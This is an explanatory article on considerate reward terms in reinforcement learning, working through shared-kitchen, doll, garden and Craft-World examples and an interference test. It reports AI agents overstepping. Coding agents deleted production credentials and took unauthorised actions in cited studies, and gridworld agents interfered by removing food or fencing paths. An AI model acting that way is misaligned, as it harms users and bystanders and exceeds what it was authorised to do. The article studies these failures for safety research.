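# Interference and over-helping when AI agents are rewarded for raising other people's attainable value

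## Considerate reward terms and unrequested help

In reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or a robot, learns by trial and error which actions earn more of a numerical reward. Designers usually write the reward for one job. A considerate term is an extra part of the reward that depends on how well other people will be able to do in the state the agent leaves behind. It can make a cooking robot wash the pan it has used. It can also make the robot rearrange cupboards that the people sharing the kitchen may have liked as they were, because an improvement for the next cook may earn as much reward as avoiding a harm.

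### Value in a shared kitchen

The kitchen example comes from *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022), which describes university students who share a kitchen and take turns using it. In *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), the same group added a robot chef that has to cook without finishing the milk, leaving a mess or contaminating the food of a student with allergies.

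A state is a full description of the kitchen at one moment, including what the fridge holds, which pans are dirty and where the robot stands. An action is anything the robot can do in a state, such as opening the fridge. Each action leads to a new state, which sometimes depends partly on chance. Each step brings a reward, which can be negative. Researchers call this model a Markov decision process. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, or gives a probability to each possible action.

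Later rewards usually count for less than immediate ones. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks them by the same proportion at every step, so with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 that lies two steps ahead counts as 8.1. The value of a state is then the total discounted reward that someone can expect to collect from that state onward. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, define it for a policy π as

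V^π(s) = E[ r(s₀, a₀) + γ · r(s₁, a₁) + γ² · r(s₂, a₂) + … ], with s₀ = s

where r(s, a) is the reward for taking action a in state s, and E means the average over whatever chance is involved. V^π is the value function. When the person collecting the rewards is someone other than the agent in training, the number it gives is that person's attainable value.

In a made-up example, a student who cooks after the robot gets 20 for a finished meal, loses 1 for every step, and does not discount future rewards. In a tidy kitchen the meal takes six steps, so the kitchen is worth 14 to the student. If the robot leaves the only large pan dirty, cooking takes four more steps and the kitchen is worth 10.

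### From side effects to harm

A robot whose reward covers only its own cooking has no reason to wash that pan. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) uses a robot to illustrate the general problem. The robot has to move a box across a room, and a vase is in its path. If only the box earns reward, the robot will probably knock the vase over. A designer who thinks of the vase can add a penalty for breaking it, but the room also has sockets and walls, and nobody can list everything a robot might damage. An objective that covers one aspect of a large environment leaves the robot indifferent to the rest, so even a tiny gain on the task can outweigh major damage elsewhere.

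Forbidding all side effects would not work either. The textbook section *13.10 Social Impact* on artint.info gives the example of a delivery robot, which should not run over cats but may be unable to avoid ants outdoors. A milder approach is to penalize the agent for changing things. Amodei and colleagues saw some sense in this, since the present state of a room may well reflect what people want and disruptions will tend to make it worse. But they wrote that avoiding side effects is "a proxy for the thing we really care about: avoiding negative externalities", meaning harm to other people, so an agent need not avoid a change that everyone likes.

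Some later work considered only the agent's own abilities. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, rewarded an agent for remaining able to carry out possible later tasks in the same environment. This protects the vase, because a later task might be to put flowers in it. It does not protect a person with a peanut allergy, because traces of peanut on the worktop would not reduce what the robot could do next.

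### The considerate term and its assumptions

Alamdari and colleagues put the other people into the formula. The acting agent, the one in training, collects its own reward at every step, and on the last step it collects something more:

- while the agent is still working: α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)
- when s′ is a final state: α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′) + γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Here r₁ is the agent's own reward for getting from state s to state s′ by action a. Each V is a value function that someone else might have, and P(V) is its probability, so the sum over all V is the expected value of the final state to others. The caring coefficients α₁ and α₂ weight the agent's own reward and the value to others, respectively. The agent is an ordinary agent that ignores everyone else when α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0, and it ignores its own reward when α₁ = 0. A variant gives each person a separate coefficient.

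In the earlier dirty-pan example, say washing the pan takes the robot two steps, each with a penalty of 1. With both coefficients at 1 and no discounting, the robot washes the pan because this raises the student's value from 10 to 14, for a net gain of 2 to the robot. With α₂ at 0.4, the student's gain is worth only 1.6 to the robot, which is less than the total penalty of 2, so the robot doesn't wash the pan.

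By design, each value function V can belong to a different person, or all of them can be guesses about one person, and the designer need not know how many people there are. Uncertainty about one person therefore has the same effect on the sum as differences among several people. A one-in-four chance that the next cook has an allergy gets exactly the same weight as one allergic cook among four.

If the whole term is applied at the last step and the final state has negative value to others, the agent takes that penalty only if it finishes, so it may do better never to finish. Alamdari and colleagues proved that this cannot happen when there is no discounting, every step gives the agent a negative reward, and at least one policy is certain to finish. Under those conditions, an agent that risked going on forever would face an unlimited penalty, while the penalty for stopping is finite. The problem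 can still occur outside those conditions, and they list it among the method's limitations.

The set-up also simplifies the other people a good deal. They act only after the agent has finished. They follow fixed policies, so they neither learn nor respond to the agent's habits, and the agent treats them as part of the environment. The reason given for this choice is that an agent in the real world often cannot compel people to cooperate. The agent also knows their value functions, or at least a distribution over them.

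The first of these is fairly easy to relax. *Be Considerate* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2021, preprint) includes a version for people who are present at the same time as the agent, in which the agent receives a share of the reward that the others probably earn at each step. An agent that has borrowed a tool then has a reason to return the tool after using it, instead of carrying it around for the whole shift. This version requires the others' reward functions instead of their value functions, and it still treats their policies as fixed.

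Knowing what others value is much harder. In most of the 2022 experiments, the agent was certain of the next person's value function. A workshop version by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects by Considering Others*, notes that the question of how to obtain a realistic distribution over value functions had not been addressed, and a wrong distribution can lead the agent to do harm. Later work has found ways to do without this information, but these have drawbacks. In *Self-Referenced Social Preferences* (2026), agents in a simulated world do not observe one another's rewards. In one variant, an agent estimates another's prospects by applying its own value function to what the other is about to see. An agent that has just cleaned a river then no longer looks badly off, since apples will soon grow for it. The estimate is good to the extent that the two agents want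 the same things, which is a strong assumption for a robot in a kitchen with several students.

Even with the right list of value functions, one person's rewards may be in the thousands and another's in the tens, and the first person's will then dominate the sum. The caring coefficients could correct for this if anyone knew what values to give them.

### Best policy and actual policy

V can also mean two things. V^π is the reward a person will collect under the policy they actually follow, while V∗, the optimal value function, is the reward they would collect under the best policy open to them. Krakovna and colleagues used V∗ for their future tasks. The 2022 formula works with either.

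The difference matters most when an agent sets out to improve things. Suppose, again with made-up numbers, that the robot moves the pans and spices to more efficient places. Someone who went straight to the new places would cook in four steps instead of six, so V∗ rises from 14 to 16. But the student opens the old cupboards first and needs nine steps, so V^π is 11. A term built on V∗ therefore rewards the robot for the rearrangement, while a term built on V^π penalizes it.

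Neither reading is reliable in general. V∗ rewards the agent for opportunities that nobody will use. V^π requires a prediction of how people will behave, and if that prediction assumes their habits stay fixed, it misses adaptation, such as the student having learned the new layout by Friday.

### Help nobody asked for

The plain average rewards gains because it doesn't compare outcomes with how things stood before. A point of value for others adds the same amount to the agent's reward whether it comes from avoiding a harm or making an improvement, so the agent will do unrequested work whenever the weighted benefit exceeds the reward it gives up by doing that work. Alamdari and colleagues pointed this out and offered a second formula that counts only losses.

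Krakovna and colleagues say an agent interferes when it departs from its default policy for a purpose other than its task. The default policy is what the agent would do if it had no task, which is often nothing. In their example, a person is eating. Once the food is gone, no later task can involve it, so an agent rewarded for keeping later tasks possible has a motive to take the food away. Interference is not always objectionable, because the definition doesn't depend on whether anybody minds. A robot that crosses the kitchen to shut a fridge that a student left open is also interfering, and the student will probably be grateful.

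Help counts as over-helping when nobody asked for it and it uses more resources than it is worth, harms a third party or is unwelcome to the person it is meant for. Paternalism is overriding people's choices for their own good, as when the robot hides the salt from a student with high blood pressure. The agent that takes the food is not being paternalistic, because it acts for the sake of later tasks, not for the diner's good.

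Good help can also be unwelcome. In *Oops, Not Now* (2026), ten people tried PEARL, an AI assistant that helps players during a game, and four of them complained that it interrupted. They rarely objected to the advice itself, and several of them liked its explanations when they had asked for them. The sample is small, but the result points to a gap in the formula. A value function that scores only how quickly the player solves the puzzle would count every one of those interruptions as a gain.

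Agents now on the market overstep as well. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, tested four coding agents on 500 harmless tasks in about 7,500 runs and recorded actions that the user had not authorised. When asked to tidy a small folder, three of the four agents also deleted the only copy of a set of production credentials. Three of the agents overstepped in 5.4% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the underlying model. The fourth, OpenHands, asks before it continues, and overstepped in 0.2% to 4.5% of runs. With the same model, Sonnet 4.6, the rate ranged from 1.1% to 27.7% depending on the agent. On matched tasks, Claude Code never overstepped when the prompt spelled out what it was allowed to touch, but did so in 17.1% of runs when that passage was missing.

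Other studies from 2026 describe similar behaviour. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), on what goes wrong when people delegate work, counts 498 instances (7.5%) of agents acting outside the intended scope and only 81 (1.2%) of agents asking for permission needlessly. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) includes cases in which a user wanted information but the agent took an action with consequences. None of this is evidence about considerate terms in particular. Qu and colleagues treat overstepping as a failure to work out what the user has authorised, and their comparison of products suggests that permission checks, which are separate from the reward, are a good part of the remedy. A considerate term that rewards gains would give such agents one more reason to overstep.

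### What the designer has to choose

*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) reviews penalties for changing the environment and breaks them down into a baseline, a measure of deviation from it and a weight. Designing a considerate reward term involves the same three choices, but the designer must first decide whether to penalize only losses, reward gains as well, or penalize every change. Penalizing every change can discourage beneficial ones. In Lindner and colleagues' example, the controller of a chemical plant discovers a free way to capture carbon dioxide, but the penalty gives it a reason not to use it.

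To measure loss and gain, the designer needs a reference state to compare the outcome with. This might be the kitchen as the robot found it, or as it would have been if the robot had done nothing.

The designer must also choose the term's weight. Lindner and colleagues say that designers using a penalty usually start with a high weight and lower it until the agent does its job. They warn that the range of useful weights may be so narrow that a designer skips it, going from an agent that does nothing to one that does damage. When the term also rewards gains, a high weight may instead lead the agent to neglect its own task to do other people's.

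The last choice is what to measure. The most obvious option is others' value, under either their best policy or their actual one, and another is the number of options left open to them. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) shows one way to settle most of these questions together. Its agent compares each action with doing nothing at that step, scores the difference with several value functions, and receives a penalty equal to the average of the negative changes.

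## What agents do when others' gains are rewarded

An agent that earns reward from others' gains will help whenever the help is cheap enough, and the formula fixes how cheap it has to be. Suppose the agent can finish its job in two ways. The helpful way costs the agent c of its own reward and raises others' expected attainable value by G. With no discounting, the helpful way adds α₂ · G to the agent's total and takes away α₁ · c, so the agent helps when

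α₂ · G > α₁ · c

Only the ratio of the two caring coefficients matters. With α₁ fixed at 1, α₂ is how much of its own reward the agent will give up for one more point of value to others.

When α₁ and α₂ are equal, the agent gives exactly the help that raises the total for everyone, including itself. If α₂ is larger than α₁, the agent also takes on jobs that reduce its own reward by more than others gain, which is over-helping even when the help is welcome. If α₂ is smaller, the agent avoids this but leaves some worthwhile help undone and some damage unrepaired. Because G is a net figure, gains to four people can offset a loss to a fifth.

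The plain term is an average, so it doesn't count each person's gain in full. If five people will all use the kitchen and each has a probability of one-fifth in the formula, a gain of 5 to one of them adds only 1 to G. The agent would need α₂ = 5 to weigh each person equally with itself. Discounting also affects the comparison, because the considerate term arrives only at the last step and every step spent helping delays it. In their 2021 preprint, Alamdari and colleagues set γ to 1, which removes this effect.

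### Doing the next person's work

For the 2022 paper, Alamdari and colleagues built four kitchen scenarios in which every action subtracts 1 point. Both coefficients were 1. The table shows how many more steps each agent needed than it would have in the untouched kitchen.

| Scenario | What the considerate agent does | Its extra steps | Next agent's extra steps | Next agent's extra steps without the considerate term |
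|---|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | closes the fridge | 1 | 0 | cannot finish |
| Peanut | disinfects the kitchen | 2 | 0 | cannot finish |
| Salt | puts the salt back within reach | 1 | 0 | cannot finish |
| Cookies | turns on the oven | 1 | −2 | 0 |

In Peanut, the acting agent's own cooking contaminates the kitchen. An ordinary clean takes one step and is enough for most cooks, but the next cook has an allergy and needs the kitchen disinfected, which takes two steps. The considerate agent takes both steps, so the next cook starts with a kitchen as good as the original. An agent that considers only its own future tasks stops after one step. The considerate agent's two extra steps are not over-helping, because it is cleaning up contamination it caused.

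In Cookies, the next agent wants to bake, and preheating the oven takes two steps, one to turn it on and one to wait. The acting agent has no mess to clear up and no use for the oven, but it turns the oven on anyway. This takes the acting agent 1 step and saves the next agent 2. By the help rule, it would do so at any α₂ above 0.5.

If the next agent is certain to bake, turning on the oven simply helps them. If the next agent bakes only with probability p, G falls to 2p, and with equal coefficients the acting agent turns on the oven whenever p is above one half. When p is just above one half, the oven heats up for nothing nearly half the time. The score counts only steps, so it leaves out the wasted fuel and the effect of a hot oven on someone who only wanted to make a salad.

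Lowering the weight α₂ does not always produce an agent that cleans up after itself and does nothing more. In the made-up shared kitchen example, washing the dirty pan loses the robot 2 points and gains the student 4, so the robot washes it when α₂ is above 0.5. The oven has the same threshold, so no value of α₂ makes the robot wash its pan and leave the oven alone.

### Moving a shared toy

The oven at least harmed nobody. In another of the 2022 experiments, six agents want to play with the same doll. Each comes in at its own entry point, walks to the doll, plays, and leaves the way it came, at a cost of 1 per step. Agent 1 is the acting agent. It goes first and can leave the doll wherever it likes. With α₁ at 1 and α₂ at 10, Alamdari and colleagues compared where the best policy leaves the doll under different reward terms:

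- With no considerate term, agent 1 walks out with the doll.
- If the term covers only agent 1's own future tasks, the doll ends up at agent 1's entry point.
- With the average value to others, it goes as close as possible to most of the agents.
- With the value to whoever is worst off, it goes where the furthest agent has the shortest walk.
- If the term counts only losses, the doll stays where it was, because moving it would harm agent 6.

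The doll's original place suits agent 6. Moving it towards the majority lengthens agent 6's walk both to the doll and back. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the move brings the doll 3 steps nearer to four agents and 5 steps further from agent 6. Over the round trip, the four save 6 steps each, or 24 in all, and agent 6 walks 10 more. The average gain over the five is 2.8 steps. If that average has a weight of 10 in agent 1's reward, agent 1 would walk up to 27 extra steps to move the doll.

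Lowering the weight α₂ limits how far agent 1 will carry the doll, but it does not protect agent 6. Agent 1 still has to put the doll down somewhere, and among places that are equally good for itself, even a tiny positive α₂ makes it choose the one that suits the majority. The worst-case version doesn't reliably protect agent 6 either, because it depends only on the agent who ends up worst off, and agent 6 can lose a good deal without becoming that agent.

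People could disagree about whether agent 6 has a complaint. If the doll belongs to everybody, the group might have chosen four shorter walks in exchange for one longer one. But agent 1 doesn't ask, and a real person in agent 6's position may have arranged their day around where the doll usually is.

### A fence around someone else's garden

Agent 6 lost out because the others outnumbered it. A bystander can also lose out to a single favoured person. In the garden experiment, three agents start at the same point and want to reach the same exit, losing 1 point per step. The shortest path crosses a garden that belongs to agent 2, who loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. In their 2024 retelling, Alamdari and colleagues call agent 2 Alice and agent 3 Bob. The caring coefficient is α₂ for Alice and α₃ for Bob. Bob's coefficient and the acting agent's own are both 1.

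The acting agent tramples the flowers when α₂ is 0 and walks around them when α₂ is 1. When α₂ is 10, it builds a fence, which lowers its own reward by 50 and means Bob has to walk around too.

The help rule gives the weight at which the fence goes up. Call the length of the detour d. The agent takes the detour at α₂ = 1, where Alice's 20 points count in full, so d must be less than 20. Bob would still cross the garden and cost Alice another 20. The fence prevents that, but it costs the agent 50 and, if Bob's detour is as long as the agent's, costs him d. The agent therefore builds the fence when

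20 · α₂ > 50 + d

When d is below 20, the threshold is between 2.5 and 3.5. At a weight of 10, the left side is 200, so the decision is clear.

If everyone counts equally, the fence does more harm than good, because it saves Alice 20 points while the agent and Bob together lose more than 50. The agent's objective includes Bob's loss, but Alice's gain has enough extra weight to outweigh it. Raising Bob's coefficient to 10 as well would not necessarily help him. The condition becomes 200 > 50 + 10 · d, so the agent still builds the fence if the detour is shorter than 15 steps, since it now gives both Alice and Bob ten times the weight it gives its own 50-point loss.

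Bob's case is weaker than agent 6's in one respect, because his short cut ran through Alice's flowers. Many people would say that Alice is entitled to a fence, although she didn't ask for one. The formula counts only points and ignores ownership, so it would give the same result for a fence across a public footpath if someone disliked walkers enough.

### The weight in Craft-World

Craft-World, a small grid modelled on the game Minecraft, gives a finer picture of how behaviour changes with the weight. To make a box, an agent needs wood, a hammer and a key to the factory, and there is only one key. In the version that Alamdari and colleagues ran in 2021 with two agents working at the same time, the other agent follows a fixed routine. If the key is missing when it needs it, it goes to a storage place near the exit and waits there. With α₁ at 1, the results were:

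| α₂ | Acting agent's reward | Other agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1/90 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| between 1/90 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

At the lowest values of α₂, the weight on the other agent's gains, the acting agent makes its box and leaves with the key. The other agent can then never finish, which is the worst outcome. By putting the key back, the acting agent loses 1 point and the other agent gains 90, so any α₂ above 1/90, or about 0.011, is enough for the acting agent to return it.

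Once α₂ passes 1, the acting agent lets the other agent take the key first and waits for that agent to come back. The acting agent loses 8 points and the other gains 8, so the additional consideration changes which agent waits but leaves the total at −58.

In the sequential version, the agents enter one after the other, and the acting agent has more ways to help. It can bring spare wood and a spare hammer to the factory, though leaving the wood there costs an extra 12 points. In 2021, Alamdari and colleagues trained the acting agent 700 times, raising the weight α₂ from 0 to 7 in steps of 0.01. At 0, the agent leaves with the key. At small positive weights, it returns the key on its way out. At high weights, it carries materials to the factory for the next agent and leaves the key near the door where that agent will enter. The next agent could have fetched the materials itself for the same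 cost or less, so the two agents' average reward falls.

A weight in the middle gives the highest total, and the help rule identifies one such weight without 700 training runs. When α₂ = α₁, the acting agent maximizes the sum of the two rewards, so no other weight can give a higher total, provided that training finds the best policy and a point is worth the same to both agents.

In an earlier experiment with a neural network, described in *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning*, Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman (2019) found a similar balance. They put a robot and a simulated human in a grid with nine batteries. The first battery each of them collects is worth 1, and each one after that is worth 0.1 less, so an even split gives the highest total. A selfishness setting controls how much the robot's gains count relative to the human's. The split was most even at 0.5, where the two count equally. At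 0.25, where the human's gains count three times as much, the robot ended up with fewer batteries than the human, who moved at random.

### Choosing the weight

Equal coefficients are a natural choice only if a point of reward means the same to everyone. That is true in a gridworld, where a point is one step, but people have no such common unit. Alamdari and colleagues call comparing people's rewards a classic philosophical problem.

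Multiplying all of a person's rewards by ten doesn't change that person's best policy, so a designer cannot infer the scale of those rewards by watching what the person does. But it does make the considerate term count that person ten times as heavily. In the garden, a weight of 10 on a loss of 20 has the same effect as a weight of 1 on a loss of 200. A designer who knows that Alice hates to see her flowers trampled still has to choose a number for that loss, and that choice also affects how much Alice counts compared with Bob.

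Rescaling everyone's values to run from 0 to 1 removes the arbitrary scale, but it also gives a student whose worst case is a longer walk to the fridge the same weight as one whose worst case is an allergic reaction.

The 2024 paper by Alamdari and colleagues mentions, but does not test, several fairer ways to combine people's values. The reward could depend only on the worst-off person, or the coefficients could be larger for people with lower expected value, as in the generalized Gini welfare function. Both methods again require a common scale, to determine who is worse off. The paper also suggests a vote, which can avoid this problem by using only rankings. But a vote based on rankings ignores how strongly people feel, so four students who slightly prefer peanuts in everything can outvote the one with the allergy.

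Lindner and colleagues, writing about impact penalties, add that the weight often has to convert units as well. For example, a penalty might count kilograms of waste while the task reward counts something else. They also explain that in optimization, a penalty with the right weight can have the same solution as a hard limit, and the weight is then the limit's Lagrange multiplier. A designer could therefore state a limit, such as "nobody's walk may get more than two steps longer", and work out the weight from it. The people sharing a kitchen could discuss that limit much more easily than a coefficient.

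In a variant of the term that rewards the agent for keeping other people's tasks possible, α₂ roughly limits how much of its own reward the agent will give up in total. Raising α₂ from 1 to 25 in this variant made the agent carry a mail-room key further so that more people could reach it. With the value-based term, α₂ sets how much the agent will give up for each point others gain, so it will give up more for larger gains, with no cap on the total.

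Lindner and colleagues warn that the useful range of weights may be narrow, and its width varies across the examples so far. A weight is useful if it prevents the damage without triggering the unwanted help. In the simultaneous Craft-World, any weight between 1/90 and 1 is useful. In the garden, assuming a detour of 4 steps, the agent spares the flowers at weights from 0.2 and builds the fence at weights from 2.7. In the kitchen with the pan and the oven, no weight is useful. The width of the range depends on which favours are available and how much effort they take, which the designer of a household robot cannot know in advance.

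### Hamilton's rule

Biologists have their own version of the help rule. In the 1960s W. D. Hamilton worked out when a gene for helping others will spread. It spreads if

r · B > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to the one it helps, and r is their genetic relatedness. This is the threshold from the start of the section, with r in place of α₂/α₁. It has attracted researchers who want a principled way to set the ratio.

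In *Inclusive Fitness as a Key Step Towards More Advanced Social Behaviors*, Rosseau, Avalos and Nowé (2025) gave each of 64 artificial agents a different string of six genes, with each gene in one of two variants. The agents played the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cooperating costs a player c and gives the opponent b. Each agent's reward was its own payoff plus h times the opponent's payoff, where h was the share of genes on which the two matched. Agents could recognise each opponent but could not see its genes. After training, they cooperated with opponents for whom h was greater than c/b, as Hamilton's rule predicts. When the reward did not include the opponent's payoff, they all defected.

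Simple learning agents find the threshold when someone has built it into their reward. These agents looked only one round ahead, though, and could help only by cooperating. Rosseau and colleagues also tested agents that could not tell opponents apart and had to use one strategy for everyone. These cooperated more when they mostly met agents with the same genes. Similarly, a kitchen robot that doesn't know who is coming next can only suit its help to the typical visitor.

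Because h never exceeds 1, none of these agents has a reason to give up more than the other side gains. Butler and Egerstedt (2025), in *Hamilton's Rule for Enabling Altruism in Multi-Agent Systems*, removed that limit. Robots have no genes, so they replaced genetic relatedness with the importance of the other robot's task divided by the importance of the robot's own. This ratio can be any positive number. Cost and benefit are both measured as progress towards a destination.

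Even with such a plain measure, units were a problem. A robot's steering changes its own progress at once, but it changes a neighbour's progress only indirectly, through the way the robots push each other apart. Butler and Egerstedt admit that the two quantities are in different units in their first, simplified example. Their full method fixes this by comparing both sides roughly at the level of acceleration instead of speed. One student's convenience and another student's allergy will be harder to compare than the progress of two robots.

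In a simulation with eight robots, one had an importance of 1,000,000, another 1,000 and the rest 1. The ordinary robots got out of the way of the most important one, and some moved away from their own goals to do it. Butler and Egerstedt proved that the group's total progress, weighted by importance, improves if every robot follows the rule and influence between robots runs both ways. With weights like these, that total barely reflects the progress of the ordinary robots. An ordinary robot would accept a setback of up to a million units for one unit of progress by the most important robot.

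Unlike an agent with a considerate term, each of their robots first works out how to reach its own goal, and the rule then filters that action. This matters for over-helping because the robot earns nothing extra for being more generous than the rule requires, whereas a reward for others' gains keeps growing as the agent increases those gains.

Butler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Altruistic Safety in Coupled Multi-Agent Systems*, extend the idea from progress to safety, so that an agent may take on extra risk to protect a neighbour with a higher priority, but someone still has to assign the priorities. In animals, relatedness is a genetic fact, and evolution explains why it belongs in Hamilton's rule. *Emergent kin selection of altruistic feeding via non-episodic neuroevolution* (2024) reproduces this in a simulation in which thousands of evolving agents come to feed their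 relatives. For a household robot, Hamilton's rule gives the designer only the form of the trade-off, which the reward formula already had. Because the robot has no relatives, the designer still has to choose how much weight to give other people's gains.

### Neural networks and language models

All the cases so far count against rewarding gains, or at least against rewarding them heavily. The best case in favour comes from a deep-learning experiment based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, a boy who smashed a water vat to save a drowning child. In *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism*, Tong, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to reach a goal on a small grid containing vats. Smashing a vat can open a shortcut but does permanent damage. In some layouts, a person is trapped in one of the vats.

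The agent's reward combines the loss-only penalty for side effects with an empathy term that counts the other person's gains as well as losses. Tong and colleagues also trained agents with each part removed in turn. With only the penalty, the agent rescued the trapped person in at most 0.3% of the final training episodes, compared with at least 99.5% with both terms. A penalty for losses gives the agent no reason to stop, because someone already in the vat is no worse off if it walks past. With only the empathy term, the agent left 0.7% of the vats standing in a basic layout with nobody to rescue, compared with 99.2% with both terms.

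Tong and colleagues tried weights from 1 to 20 and got nearly the same behaviour in most layouts, except that at 1 the agent sometimes smashed empty vats to take a short cut. The useful range looks much wider than in the kitchen, but here rescue is the only help the agent can give, the trapped person never moves, and no one would refuse the help. The experiment shows that an agent rewarded for gains will do something important that a loss-only agent won't, but not whether it would also make changes people don't want, such as rearranging their furniture.

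Training on summed rewards is the nearest equivalent, for language models, to a caring coefficient of 1. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), copies of a small model, Qwen-2.5-7B, played games in which cooperation benefits the group but cheating benefits the individual. Models trained on the sum of both players' rewards became cooperative. Other models, trained with a method called Advantage Alignment, cooperated with these partners and avoided exploitation by models trained only on their own reward. A fixed caring coefficient, by contrast, counts the other player's gain at the same rate however that player behaves.

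Some language models behave as if they put a weight on others' gains, though nobody chose that weight. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) describes two groups of models in a simulated society with conflicting interests. Gemini 2.5 Pro and the DeepSeek models pursued the collective good even at a cost to themselves, while o1-mini, o3-mini and Qwen2.5-7B started out selfish and became more altruistic after reading social norms on a message board. All of these models are now old, so the grouping is probably a poor guide to current ones. But a designer who adds a considerate term to a language model may still be adding it to a weight the model already has.

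Psychologists measure such a weight in people with Social Value Orientation, a test in which someone divides resources between themselves and another person. The choices show how much the other's welfare counts. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) uses it to make language models play a social dilemma more as people do. The test could also give a designer a starting figure for α₂/α₁, but that figure would be the weight people actually give to others when dividing resources, which may not be the weight they want a robot to give them.

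Rewarding an agent for others' gains is safest when the agent cannot take anything from anyone. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a language model acts as a planner that controls how precise other agents' information is. Better information never lowers an agent's expected reward in the paper's setup, so a planner that aims to benefit the others always raises their total welfare. Biased planners cut total welfare by 40 to 50% when their aims conflicted with the others' interests. There is no such guarantee with the doll, because any place nearer to one agent may be further from another.

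None of these experiments added a considerate term to a language model's reward and then gave the model access to other people's files. The closest evidence comes from coding agents, whose developers may never have rewarded them for other people's gains in this sense. *SNARE* (2026) generates harmless tasks designed to lead coding agents to do more than the user asked, and the agents did so in 19.51% of cases. The software around the model explained more of the variation than the model itself, which is consistent with the differences between products that Qu and colleagues found.

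*SNARE* searches for tasks that lead agents to overstep, so its figure does not estimate how often they overstep in ordinary use. It also counts any net change in the number of files as overstepping, so an extra file the user would have welcomed scores the same as one the user would have deleted.

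## Testing a reward term for a motive to interfere

Observers can't tell why an agent overstepped just by watching it. A coding agent may delete a file because it misread the request, while a kitchen robot may turn on an oven because doing so increases its reward. Krakovna and colleagues devised a test that examines only the reward, so a designer who has a model of the environment can apply it on paper before training anything.

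### The no-reward test

The idea began with examples. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, described agents that stop other people from changing things, because the penalty for irreversible changes applies no matter who makes them. The 2020 paper turned this into a definition, which a designer can use as a procedure:

1. Fix a default policy π′, such as doing nothing.
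2. Set the task reward to zero everywhere, so that the agent can earn only the added term.
3. For each policy π, work out the total discounted reward it can expect from the starting state. This is its no-reward value, W(π).
4. Look for a policy with W(π) > W(π′). If there is one, the term creates an interference incentive.

With the task reward gone, whatever the agent gains by departing from the default must come from the added term.

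An added reward term passes the test only if no policy earns more from it than the default does. In a small environment, the designer can use a standard planning algorithm to find the policy that earns the most from the term, then compare it with the default. In a large environment, the designer can't be sure of having found that policy, so a search can show that a term fails but not that it passes.

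### A two-state example

The worked example in the 2020 paper has two states, x₀ and x₁. The agent starts in x₀, where action a moves it permanently to x₁ and action b keeps it in x₀. The default policy always chooses a. For instance, x₀ could be a meal on the table and x₁ an empty plate, with a meaning that the agent leaves the diner alone and b that it holds the meal out of reach.

The added term rewards the agent for keeping future tasks possible. Task 0 is to reach x₀ and has probability F(0), and task 1 is to reach x₁ and has probability F(1). A completed task is worth 1, multiplied by γ for every step it takes. From x₀, task 0 is worth 1 because the agent is already there, and task 1 is worth γ. From x₁, task 1 is worth 1, and task 0 is worth 0 because the agent can't reach x₀.

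Krakovna and colleagues treat γ as the probability that the current task continues for another step, so 1 − γ is the probability that a future task begins instead. With β as the weight of the term, the agent earns at each step:

- in x₀: (1 − γ) · β · [F(0) + γ · F(1)]
- in x₁: (1 − γ) · β · F(1)

Suppose γ is 0.9 and the two tasks are equally likely. A step in x₀ then earns 0.095β and a step in x₁ earns 0.05β. The default policy and the policy of staying put both earn 0.095β at the first step, so that step doesn't affect the comparison. The discount factors for the later steps, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, add up to 9. The default spends all those steps in x₁ and earns 9 × 0.05β = 0.45β. Staying put earns more, 9 × 0.095β = 0.855β, so the term fails the test.

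For other values of γ, the discount factors add up to γ/(1 − γ), which cancels the 1 − γ in the reward for each step:

- the default earns γ · β · F(1)
- staying put earns γ · β · [F(0) + γ · F(1)]

Staying put therefore earns more when F(0) + γ · F(1) > F(1), or

F(0) > (1 − γ) · F(1)

The left side is the benefit of keeping task 0 possible, and the right side is the loss from being one step further away from task 1. That loss is small when γ is close to 1. At γ = 0.9, the agent has a motive to hold on to the meal unless an empty plate is at least ten times as likely to be useful as a full one. At γ = 0.99, it must be at least a hundred times as likely. The condition does not contain the weight β, so a designer cannot remove the motive by lowering β. A gridworld agent with this kind of reward interfered in a similar way, taking sushi off a conveyor belt before a diner could eat it.

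### Applying the test to the considerate term

Neither Krakovna's group nor Alamdari's applied the test to the expected-value considerate term, so the argument here extends their work.

Setting α₁ to 0 removes the agent's own reward, so a designer can compare policies by their end states alone. The reward term passes the test if no other policy would leave others better off on average than the default does, and fails otherwise.

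This test is very hard to pass because doing nothing must already give others as much as the agent ever could, which is true in few kitchens. In the Cookies kitchen, the chance to preheat the oven is enough to cause a failure at any positive α₂.

Alamdari and colleagues prove that their agent finishes, but the proof relies on a negative reward at every step, which the test removes. Without that reward, a policy can rank higher just because it finishes or because it doesn't, regardless of whether it helps. If the next cook's value is −8, an agent that never finishes earns 0 and beats every policy that finishes. If others' values are positive, a robot that stands still forever as its default earns nothing, and any policy that finishes beats it. The test can avoid both problems by giving every policy the same number of steps and applying the term to whatever state the kitchen is in at the end.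 Discounting then shrinks every policy's earnings by the same factor, so it cannot change the ranking.

Whether a particular policy beats doing nothing also depends on which value function the designer uses. With the earlier made-up numbers, rearranging the cupboards scores 2α₂ higher than doing nothing under V∗, but lower than doing nothing under V^π. Preheating the oven might still beat doing nothing under V^π.

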